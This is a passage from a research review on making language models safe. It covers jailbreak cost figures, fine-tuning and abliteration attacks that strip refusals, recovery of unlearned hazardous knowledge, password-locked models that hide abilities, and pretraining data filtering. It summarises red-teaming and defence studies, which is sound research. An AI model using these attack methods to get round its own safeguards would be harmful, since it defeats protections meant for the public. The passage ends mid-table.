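Without treatment, the model trained on abusive 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but after every treatment it was less toxic. DPO barely changed the clean model's toxicity score but lowered the 4chan model's by 22 points, so the benefit of training on 4chan text is not limited to steering. On a second set of prompts, after DPO, the clean model scored 29.67 for toxicity and the 4chan model scored 13.02.

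Steered models became less toxic as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, and more toxic beyond that, though they stayed less toxic than the clean model. With DPO, the scores were about the same at 10% and 15% and worse at 20%. Li and colleagues expect the best share to differ in other models and advise developers to find it by experiment.

Strong steering also made both models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Loss (lower is better) rose from 2.62 to 3.23 in the 4chan model and from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean one. The results with weak steering support the paper's method better. On ToxiGen, the weakly steered 4chan model was less toxic than the strongly steered clean one, and its loss was only 2.65. The advantage was smaller on the second set of prompts, where weak steering of the 4chan model gave about the same toxicity as medium steering of the clean one, with a slightly smaller increase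 in loss.

The comparison included two methods similar to conditional training, which attach a toxicity score or a descriptive sentence to the training text. These models scored 22.02 and 18.99 on ToxiGen, a little worse than the weakly steered 4chan model and far better than the clean model with DPO. On the second set they scored close to 30, hardly better than the untreated clean model. The DPO and fine-tuning baselines used clean data. If the labelled models did too, there was very little toxic text to label, which would make this a poor test of labelling.

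This is the best experimental case for training on everything and correcting the model afterwards, and it partly answers Korbak and colleagues' objection to learning a behaviour and then unlearning it. The experiment tested a single trait in models with about a billion weights and a short pretraining run. That trait is a propensity, and the results don't suggest that adding dangerous laboratory procedures to the data would make a model safer. The models were also trained to predict the abusive text like any other text. Wang and colleagues found that a model can learn to recognise toxic text without being rewarded for predicting it, so a model may not need to practise writing abuse to form the cleaner representation.

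Resistance to attack improved less than everyday behaviour. Li and colleagues ran GCG against the clean and 10% models on 200 harmful requests. Strong steering lowered the attack success rate from around 80% in both models to 46% in the clean model and 38.5% in the 10% model. The difference of 15 requests is small enough to be chance. They did not attack the models trained with DPO. Anyone who controls the model could also steer it towards toxicity, and a cleaner direction should make that easier, though Li and colleagues did not try it.

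### The effort needed to jailbreak deployed systems

Companies put far more work into the assistants they sell than researchers put into a model with a billion weights. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests these assistants before and after release, measures their resistance by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, but needed more than seven hours and a new technique to break the later one. Both times are for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

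The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The systems therefore still had the knowledge they had refused to give, and the seven hours were the time needed to extract it.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that one model, with the same weights in both cases, took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Xander Davies, who works on the institute's jailbreak testing, attributes the difference to companies' targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training for particular subjects. The 10-minute figure is probably the better guide to what general preference training achieves without that investment, at least against experts. Davies calls time a rough measure and expects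 attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve.

More intelligent models do not seem to be much more resistant to jailbreaks. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found that scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models.

Figures from 2026 show an even wider spread. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For Grok 4.5 the cost was $58 across all the subjects tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was less than $300. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak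 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using it would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

These prices are for an attacker with little skill. An expert who learns from failed attempts could do better, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The automatic grader may also have missed some successful attacks. The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states that, in a check against human judgements, the grader missed 21 of 85 harmful answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

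In a public competition in November 2026, recorded in the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and got past the safeguards in 2.8% of attempts. About three quarters of the participants never succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 230 tries for an even chance of success against GPT-6.1 Terra and about six against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A single success in this competition is a weaker result than a universal jailbreak, so these rates don't contradict FAR.AI's failure to break the strongest models.

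### The model without its filters

Most of these figures cover the trained model together with any classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. FAR.AI's tests also include monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. We therefore can't tell from a price of $14,000 how hard preference training alone makes it to elicit harmful behaviour.

Comparisons between closed and open-weight models have the same problem. The safety index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. An attacker would face the same conditions, but if a closed model scores better, the reason may be the service's safety classifiers rather than the model's training.

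SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks, was able to test GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its biological classifiers because OpenAI gave it several versions of the system before release, all built on the same underlying model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which the model was asked to help evade the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. With all production safeguards running, the system refused every request. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version refused 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped, which SecureBio considered risky because the same help could also work for harmful sequences.

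The production system refused every request, so testing it alone would not have revealed the model's failures without the classifiers. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all such requests without the classifiers, so this was a lapse in one version and not a general feature of preference training. SecureBio reported the lapse and, a week after delivering its preliminary findings, received an updated version from OpenAI that refused 100% of the requests even with the classifiers off.

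The lapse and the repair both suggest that trained refusals are changeable. A version with neither kind of biological safeguard scored 69.8% on the same task, so the model had the ability throughout. However, the test used no jailbreaks, and a model that refuses every plain request may still comply with a disguised one. SecureBio argues for keeping both the trained refusal and the classifier, because an attacker might get past the classifier and a company might switch it off for trusted customers.

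Filters and refusals also fail in different circumstances. A classifier still works when an attacker persuades the model to cooperate, and it can block a response at any point in the answer, but it offers no protection once the weights are public. Korbak and colleagues red-teamed conditionally trained models without such a filter, so their results are more comparable to SecureBio's test with the classifiers off than to FAR.AI's prices.

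### The origin of a jailbroken answer

A successful jailbreak proves that input alone can elicit a behaviour, but not how the model acquired it. A model that drafts a convincing letter to defraud a pensioner may have learned from fraudsters' own guides, or it may be combining what it knows about banks, formal letters and persuasion. The transcript could look the same in both cases, but filtering out the guides would have made much difference only in the first.

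To distinguish them, researchers have to attack two models that differ only in whether they trained on the harmful text. The experiment by Li and colleagues comes close to this comparison. Without steering, GCG succeeded on 80% of requests against the model trained on clean data and on 82% against the model trained with 4chan data. Leaving out a large amount of abusive text made almost no difference to how often the model complied with harmful requests under this attack.

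This may be weak evidence about filtering in general. A model would not learn most of what those requests asked for from abusive forum posts, and C4's filters did not remove every description of a crime. Compliance is also a weak test, especially for a model this small. The UK AI Security Institute warns that compliance rates do not show whether an answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. If a procedure depends on a few specialised facts, a model that has never seen them may comply just as readily but get the answer wrong, unless it can work them out.

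## Fine-tuning attacks on safety training and unlearning

A model that resists every jailbreak tried so far may still fail against the next one. Testers can't try every possible input because there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, as Che, Casper and colleagues point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025).

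Fine-tuning avoids that search. The attacker collects examples of the behaviour and trains the model on them, and the training algorithm determines how to change the weights. In the same study, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of five prompt-based attacks on 64 of 65 models. Fine-tuning is therefore usually a harder test of a model than prompting, and for open-weight models it is also a realistic one.

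### The relearning test and its control

Fine-tuning is hard to use as a test for existing capabilities because it can also teach new ones. A model that writes Korean after fine-tuning on Korean text may have had that ability before, or it may have just learned it. The speed of the change helps distinguish the two. Ten sentences are too few to learn Korean from, so a model that becomes fluent after ten must already have had the ability, while one that needs a billion words probably started without it.

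Deeb and Roger (2024) argue in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that the number of training steps needed to recover a suppressed ability means little without a baseline. Recovery in 500 steps is fast if a model that never had the ability needs 50,000 steps to learn it, but unremarkable if that model needs 600. The natural baseline is a control model of the same design whose developer left the relevant text out of pretraining. Researchers can retrain both models on the same examples. If the suppressed model learns much faster than the control, the ability was still in its weights, but if the two learn at about the same rate, the ability has probably gone.

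Such a control requires pretraining a second model, so most studies omit it. Instead, they use very small attacks, or training examples that don't contain the answers they test. This works reasonably well for knowledge, since ten unrelated paragraphs can't teach a model virology. It works less well for a propensity such as abusiveness, because even a model pretrained on clean text might become abusive after a few examples.

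### Safety training as a wrapper

The early results did not have this control, but the attacks used so little data that their effects were hard to explain as new learning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) jailbroke GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's customer service on as few as ten examples. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets also weakened the safety training of the models they tested, though less. Maini and colleagues later saw a similar effect with the maths problems.

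Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) offered an explanation in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a minimal transformation on top of them, which they call a "wrapper", that makes the abilities seem to have changed. When they trained the model further on a task that needed a wrapped ability, the ability returned after only a few gradient steps (single updates of the weights). If safety training is such a wrapper, ten examples may be enough to remove it, and training on something unrelated can damage it by accident.

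### Password-locked models

With an ordinary model, researchers can only infer that an ability was there before the attack. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, knew it was there because they hid it themselves. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, for example, a coding model with 7 billion weights wrote programs as poor as those of a model with 1 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without the password, and measured how much of the hidden performance returned.

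On tasks with long answers (writing code, solving maths problems and explaining errors in code), a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the performance the model showed with the password. Training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. The explanations of code errors never quite reached the level the model showed with the password, probably because it could not imitate the demonstrations well.

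Unlocking one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Training the locked model on a mediocre model's answers made it better than the mediocre model, but often left it well short of its hidden ability. Attackers without good demonstrations can instead use reinforcement learning, marking the model's attempts as right or wrong. This recovered most of the coding ability, but it worked poorly on maths, where the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

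A bad tag works much like a password, but it unlocks behaviour the developer doesn't want. Deleting the tag before release would stop people from typing it, but the password experiments suggest that a few demonstrations could bring the behaviour back without it. Good demonstrations of abuse are easy to find or write, but an attacker who needs the model's help with a dangerous laboratory procedure probably can't supply correct demonstrations of it.

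However, these models learned their passwords in fine-tuning, whereas a conditionally trained model learns its tags throughout pretraining. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained small models, with 18 million weights, that were locked from the start. The models had to apply a series of simple functions to a string of digits, and half of the functions did nothing without the password. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by fine-tuning, though the amount was still small.

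Greenblatt and colleagues describe this as the part of their work closest to Korbak's, and it fits the finding that labels work better when introduced early. If the result holds for large models, early labels make a fine-tuning attack take a few times more resources, which would stop almost no one. But a toy model that computes with digits is weak evidence about how a tagged language model would behave. The experiment also hid a skill, while the tags discussed here mark bad behaviour.

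### How unlearning methods work

Later training may only hide what a model learned in pretraining. Unlearning methods try to remove it instead, without repeating pretraining. *K-Bench* (2026) divides these methods into those that change the weights and those that intervene while the model runs, for example by corrupting the input or editing activations. Only the first kind can protect an open-weight model.

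These methods normally use a forget set, such as papers on dangerous pathogens, and a retain set, such as Wikipedia articles. Gradient difference is among the simplest. If L is the loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts a text, it minimises

L(retain set) − L(forget set)

The model gets worse at predicting the forget set and stays good at predicting other text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) resembles DPO with only the rejected answers. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations instead of the output. It pushes the activations in certain layers towards a random direction when the model reads text from the forget set, and holds them near their original values when the model reads other text.

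Circuit breaking also scrambles the activations. Suppose that h is the model's original activation in some layer for a given text, and h′ is the activation after training. The method trains small adapters in several layers with two aims:

- On harmless text, it keeps h′ as close to h as possible, so that the model works as before.
- On harmful text, it brings the cosine similarity between h′ and h down to zero.

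RMU pushes activations in a direction chosen in advance, whereas circuit breaking accepts any direction unrelated to the original. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of circuit breaking as erasing all the information about harmful examples that a linear classifier could read from the activations. The later layers then receive nothing coherent to process, however the attacker words the request. But circuit breaking changes the model through adapters added to the original weights, so it comes close to being a literal wrapper around the original model.

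### Recovering unlearned knowledge

Most tests of unlearning use WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used the biology questions to compare two unlearning methods with DPO. All three versions started from Zephyr 7B, and the DPO version was trained to refuse questions on the same hazardous subjects. Each model's answer was the option to which it gave the highest probability, so a model could not score low simply by refusing.

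| Accuracy on hazardous biology | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| With the suppressing direction removed from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| With an optimised string before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

The original model's accuracy was 64.4%. RMU, NPO and DPO each reduced this to nearly the level of random guessing. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, which by design contains none of the hazardous material, restored 92% of the lost accuracy for RMU, 66% for NPO and 80% for DPO. Fine-tuning on 1,000 such examples restored all the lost accuracy in all three models.

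RMU, which its developers designed to remove hazardous knowledge, was thus easier to undo than ordinary preference training. But Łucki and colleagues could read the right answers off the intermediate layers of the preference-trained (DPO) model more easily than off those of the RMU or NPO model. They see signs of deeper removal in NPO, but their version of it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 58.1% to 52.1%. They conclude that unlearning, like safety training, mostly obscures knowledge.

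Deeb and Roger began with a stricter definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a method has really removed this fact, the model's weights should be the same, apart from the randomness of training, as they would be if the true date were 1949. In formal terms, let θ be the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning and Y the correct answer. Removal means that the mutual information between the last two, the amount that one reveals about the other, is zero:

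I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Nobody can directly compute how much information remains in a large model's weights after unlearning, so researchers estimated it with an attack. They took sets of facts that are hard to infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. If accuracy on those 157 rises, the answers must have been in the weights already, because learning when one treaty was signed doesn't help a model date an earthquake.

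The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on facts left out of the retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining. For knowledge that Llama 3 8B had acquired in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method, including gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Even when RMU was applied to the dates so aggressively that accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%, retraining recovered most of the dates.

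Results differed for facts learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people and then applied unlearning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. A control model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all the answers, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what complete removal would give.

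Because of this difference, a study that teaches a model something artificial and then shows that a method removes it may overestimate how well the method works on knowledge from pretraining. The test could also miss hidden knowledge if a method hides each fact separately, so that recovering some facts doesn't reveal the rest. The test applies only to independent facts, not to a general skill such as programming.

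Che and colleagues tested the widest range of methods. They applied eight of them to Llama 3 8B Instruct and attacked the results with five prompt-based attacks and six that alter the activations or weights. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the original model and four of the methods, along with a score for the quality of long answers, which reflects fluency:

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality (0 to 1) |
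|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Tampering attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Circuit breaking struck the best balance between removing the target knowledge and keeping everything else. The best prompt attack raised the model's accuracy on that knowledge by only two points, but the best tampering attack raised it by 40, so testers who used only prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

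TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, was the only method that largely resisted them. It also damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently, so Che and colleagues call TAR's robustness unremarkable. They had no control model, and some of their attacks used biology papers from the forget set, so the attacks may have taught some of this material. But a single step on 64 examples can't plausibly teach that much biology from scratch, which suggests the models still had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger's design supports the same conclusion.

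### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

These failures could mean that the methods train models towards the wrong outputs, and that unlearning would last if the model behaved exactly like one that had never known the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and a control on the English text alone. They then used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce another's output probabilities. One student was the bilingual model and the other was a new network with random weights. Both learned to imitate the control almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English.

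When the researchers fine-tuned all three models on Korean, the student that had started as the bilingual model relearned the language quickly, while the fresh student learned it about as slowly as the control. The two students had behaved almost identically before the attack, so the difference must have come from what remained in the weights. An arithmetic experiment, in which the models kept addition and subtraction but lost multiplication and division, gave the same result.

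This is a serious problem for preference training as well as unlearning, because both adjust what an existing network does, and in this experiment even a perfect target for the network's behaviour did not remove the old ability. The experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to suppress the ability with an ordinary unlearning method and then distil the suppressed model into a fresh one. Lee, Foote and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. In every case the fresh model relearned the ability more slowly than the unlearned model it had copied, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The copy was worse when the original unlearning had done more damage to the abilities it was supposed to keep.

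UNDO is a version of this method that takes less computing power than training a fresh model. It mixes random noise into the suppressed model's weights, which damages all of its abilities, and then repairs the wanted ones by distillation. More noise makes the model more robust, but the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80% of the computing power, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

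UNDO was less impressive on a more realistic problem. It slowed relearning when applied to Gemma 2 2B and the WMDP questions, but it lowered the MMLU score by about five points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair, since they used text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

Distillation might also help with conditional training. A developer could distil the model's behaviour under the good tag into an untrained network and release only that network, which would never have trained on text marked with the bad tag. This is a guess, because the distillation experiments did not include tagged models.

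### How small the attacks were

A small attack that succeeds is strong evidence against a safeguard, but one that fails is weak evidence in its favour. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues compared the largest fine-tuning attacks in ten earlier studies that tried to recover biological knowledge from models with at least a billion weights. Here are the figures for some of them:

| Study | Most examples | Most steps |
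|---|---|---|
| Hu et al. (2024) | 15 | 8 |
| Fan et al. (2025) | 20 | 15 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 16 |
| Sheshadri et al. (2024) | 2 | 20 |
| Tamirisa et al. | 54,258 | 500 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 1,570 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 80,000 | 10,000 |

Four of the ten earlier studies stopped their attacks at 20 steps or fewer, but a determined attacker has no reason to stop there. The figures give each study's longest run, and successful attacks often needed far fewer steps. The rows are only roughly comparable because batch sizes, models and learning rates differ. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran their own attacks for 17 hours on two high-end processors, which is within reach of a small group, to compare filtered pretraining data with circuit breaking.

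Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against such attacks, according to *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit meant to make the tests more uniform. It runs both harmful and benign fine-tuning, then measures what the model can still do, because an attack that leaves a model barely working is of little use to the attacker.

### Safeguards built to withstand fine-tuning

Some of these defences, such as TAR and SEAM, make fine-tuning itself harder. Researchers have used TAR to protect refusals as well as to hide biological knowledge. SEAM links harmful and harmless tasks so that training on the harmful ones ruins the model's general performance. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) points out that these defences assume the attacker has to fine-tune. A pretrained model already contains a great deal of knowledge about harmful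 subjects, so an attacker may only need to stop it refusing.

They tried two well-known attacks that involve no training. One is prefilling with a fixed, generic opening. The other, abliteration, estimates the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to refusing and removes it from the weights. The table gives the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on three sets of harmful requests, before and after abliteration:

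| Requests | Ordinary safety training | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration. Prefilling alone had much less effect at this size, usually adding less than ten points. The abliteration figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because they count a request as successful if any of 96 variants worked on it. But ten variants chosen in advance achieved 85% of the full rate on average, so an attacker doesn't need a long search.

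TAR looks stronger, but it again greatly reduced the model's general capability. The protected model scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the model with ordinary safety training. TAR's resistance also seems to depend heavily on how the developer trains the safeguard. In a separate experiment with the same model and the BeaverTails requests, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time instead of 26%.

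Fine-tuning is therefore not always the strictest test. In that second experiment, fine-tuning attacks on TAR succeeded on 50.4% of requests, far fewer than abliteration did. A defence can score well on relearning speed because it obstructs fine-tuning, even if another attack can still recover the knowledge.

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning, a defence that simulates abliteration during training and penalises the model for the harmful answers it would then give. On the small Gemma 3 1B, this lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, but the model also began refusing 11% of harmless requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, combining it with TAR gave the best protection against both kinds of attack, but fine-tuning still succeeded on 43% of harmful requests and abliteration on 67%, compared with 76.6% and 99% for the model with ordinary safety training. Kuo and colleagues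 conclude that robust safety for open-weight models will probably require removing harmful knowledge rather than relying on refusals.

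## Fine-tuning attacks on models trained on filtered data

Unlearning and refusal training are applied to a model that already has the unwanted knowledge, and a little fine-tuning usually brings that knowledge back. If a developer filters the subject out of the pretraining data, the model should never learn it, and an attacker would have to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, with larger models and longer attacks than earlier studies.

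### A filter for dangerous biology

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Every model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture that included many scientific papers. The models differed in how strictly the researchers filtered the training text.

The full filter first flags any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on dangerous pathogens and related topics. A small classifier then selects which flagged documents to discard. The strictest version skips the classifier and discards all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the later mixture.

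That version removes a good deal of ordinary biology text. On labelled test documents, the list flagged 98% of the target papers, but only about half of the documents it flagged were target papers. A milder version applied the classifier to the later mixture and removed 4.96% of it. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

The researchers avoided testing for real weapons knowledge by using the biology questions from WMDP, the harmless proxy that most unlearning studies use. Many of these questions can be guessed from the answer options alone. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three other language models all answered nearly a third of the questions correctly without seeing the question. The researchers dropped those questions, which left 868. In a separate test, they hid the list of options and measured the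 probability the model assigned to each answer on its own. Random guessing scores about 25% on both tests.

| Training data | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The strictly filtered model scored no better than chance when the answer options were hidden, but both filtered models scored about ten points above chance when the options were shown. They may have kept some relevant knowledge, or it may still be possible to answer some of the remaining questions by clever guessing. Filtering hardly reduced the models' general knowledge.

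### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 papers that accompany the WMDP biology questions. The longest attacks ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, equal to about 0.06% of each model's training tokens. They report that the filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by circuit breaking, the strongest post-training defence they tried.

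"Withstood" here means the models learned slowly. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) take the same result to mean that an attacker needs up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance.

Benign fine-tuning is a better test of what the weights contain. The researchers repeated the attack with Wikipedia text in place of the biology papers. Such text teaches a model little about the test subjects, so any large gain would have had to come from knowledge already in the weights. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. By contrast, fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples undid most of the unlearning that Łucki and colleagues tested.

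The filter, the attack and the test all come from the same benchmark, WMDP. The filter's list of terms and many of the test questions came from WMDP's papers, so the filter fitted the test unusually well. A developer who has to decide what counts as dangerous in all of biology would not have that advantage.

Filtering also resisted one attack less well than circuit breaking did. The attack perturbs the model's internal activations while it answers. It raised the filtered models' scores when the options were visible but not when they were hidden, so the researchers suspect that it made the models better at guessing. A failed experiment also suggests that better guessing can raise scores on the test. The researchers added false papers, rewritten by another model, to the training data, hoping to make the subject harder to learn. The papers often raised the scores instead, perhaps because they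 made the model familiar enough with the vocabulary to spot likely answers.

### Information supplied in the prompt

Models trained on filtered data can still use information given in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write another 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well, much as the unfiltered model did. Circuit breaking prevented this because it also disrupts the model's processing of such text in the prompt.

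The two defences complement each other, and models with both did better against several attacks than models with either alone. None of the models withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the abstract.

How much this matters depends on where the abstract comes from. An attacker who already has the right paper may gain little from a model that can repeat it, and the researchers note that anyone can use a search tool without a language model. A model that could explain a difficult paper or combine information from ten papers would help more, but this test of short abstracts does not measure those abilities. The weakness can even be useful for a closed service, because a company could connect a filtered model to a restricted library for trusted customers only.

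### The cost of an attack

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can usually run several thousand. Maiwald and colleagues estimate one full run of the attack costs about $50 in rented computing time.

O'Brien's team expects training data to be the main obstacle for attackers. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to create, and the team suggests that good attack data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. The WMDP figure is only a loose guide. It includes the cost of writing test questions, which an attacker does not need, and the biology papers came from PubMed, a public database. But WMDP is deliberately harmless, and text explaining a truly dangerous procedure should be harder to find or write. The team says that nobody yet understands how the effort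 put into such a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

The argument from data costs fails when the withheld data is public. Maiwald and colleagues withheld viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences instead of words, with up to 3 billion weights. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good on others. Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, using less than $80 of computing time even for the largest model.

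Fine-tuning on harmless data also recovered part of the capability lost to filtering. After fine-tuning only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, the largest filtered model got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score on one benchmark and 33% on another. The unfiltered model gained more from the same fine-tuning, so a gap remained. The result still suggests that ordinary biology data would have been a harder test for *Deep Ignorance* than Wikipedia text was.

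### Filtering single tokens

Discarding whole documents is crude, because a harmless article may contain a few sentences on the unwanted subject. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in the English pages it was trained on. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

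They labelled the tokens in a sample of text by which internal features of a larger model each one activated, then trained a small classifier on the sample to label the rest. They filtered the medical tokens in two ways. In masking, the model reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them, as in the masked version of Wang and colleagues' method. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's biology ability less than filtering documents did.

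The main result is a measure of how ignorant the filtered model is. Let C be the computing power used to train it, and let C₀ be the computing power with which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well. Then

slowdown = C / C₀

In models with 1.8 billion weights, document filtering slowed learning about 30-fold and token removal slowed it over 7,000-fold. The model trained with token removal had learned about as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored close to chance on two medical exams, and some of its free-form answers were nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

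The figure of 7,000 is uncertain because it probably comes from extending the trend below the smallest model. The models in the study ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, so if the training text grew in proportion, their computing budgets differed by a factor of only about 900. The direction of the trend is clearer, since the slowdown grew with model size under both kinds of filtering. This happened because unfiltered models learned more medicine as they grew and filtered models gained much less.

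Filtering could also make a model harder to control, since Lee, Han and Yun expect a model that lacks knowledge of a topic to refuse less precisely. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and almost never refused ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

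Their explanation is that a model can recognise words it has barely encountered, and refusing whatever looks unfamiliar is an easy rule to learn. This rule only works when the model should refuse a whole subject. The filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who wanted a model to discuss one and refuse the other would still face the problem that Lee, Han and Yun describe.

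### Ignorance and the speed of relearning

A slowdown of 7,000 describes the model before anyone attacks it, so it does not mean that an attack takes 7,000 times as much compute. Fine-tuning can teach the filtered material far more quickly than training from scratch, because the model has already learned English, biology and much else.

Rathi and Radford measured relearning separately, by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the test with their own models and added another method, which they call suppression. It filters out medical documents and then, after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, adds one step that makes the model worse at predicting the most medical of them.

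The table compares how many tokens each method forced the attacker to use, with document filtering set to 1:

| Method | Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion weights | Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1 | 1 |
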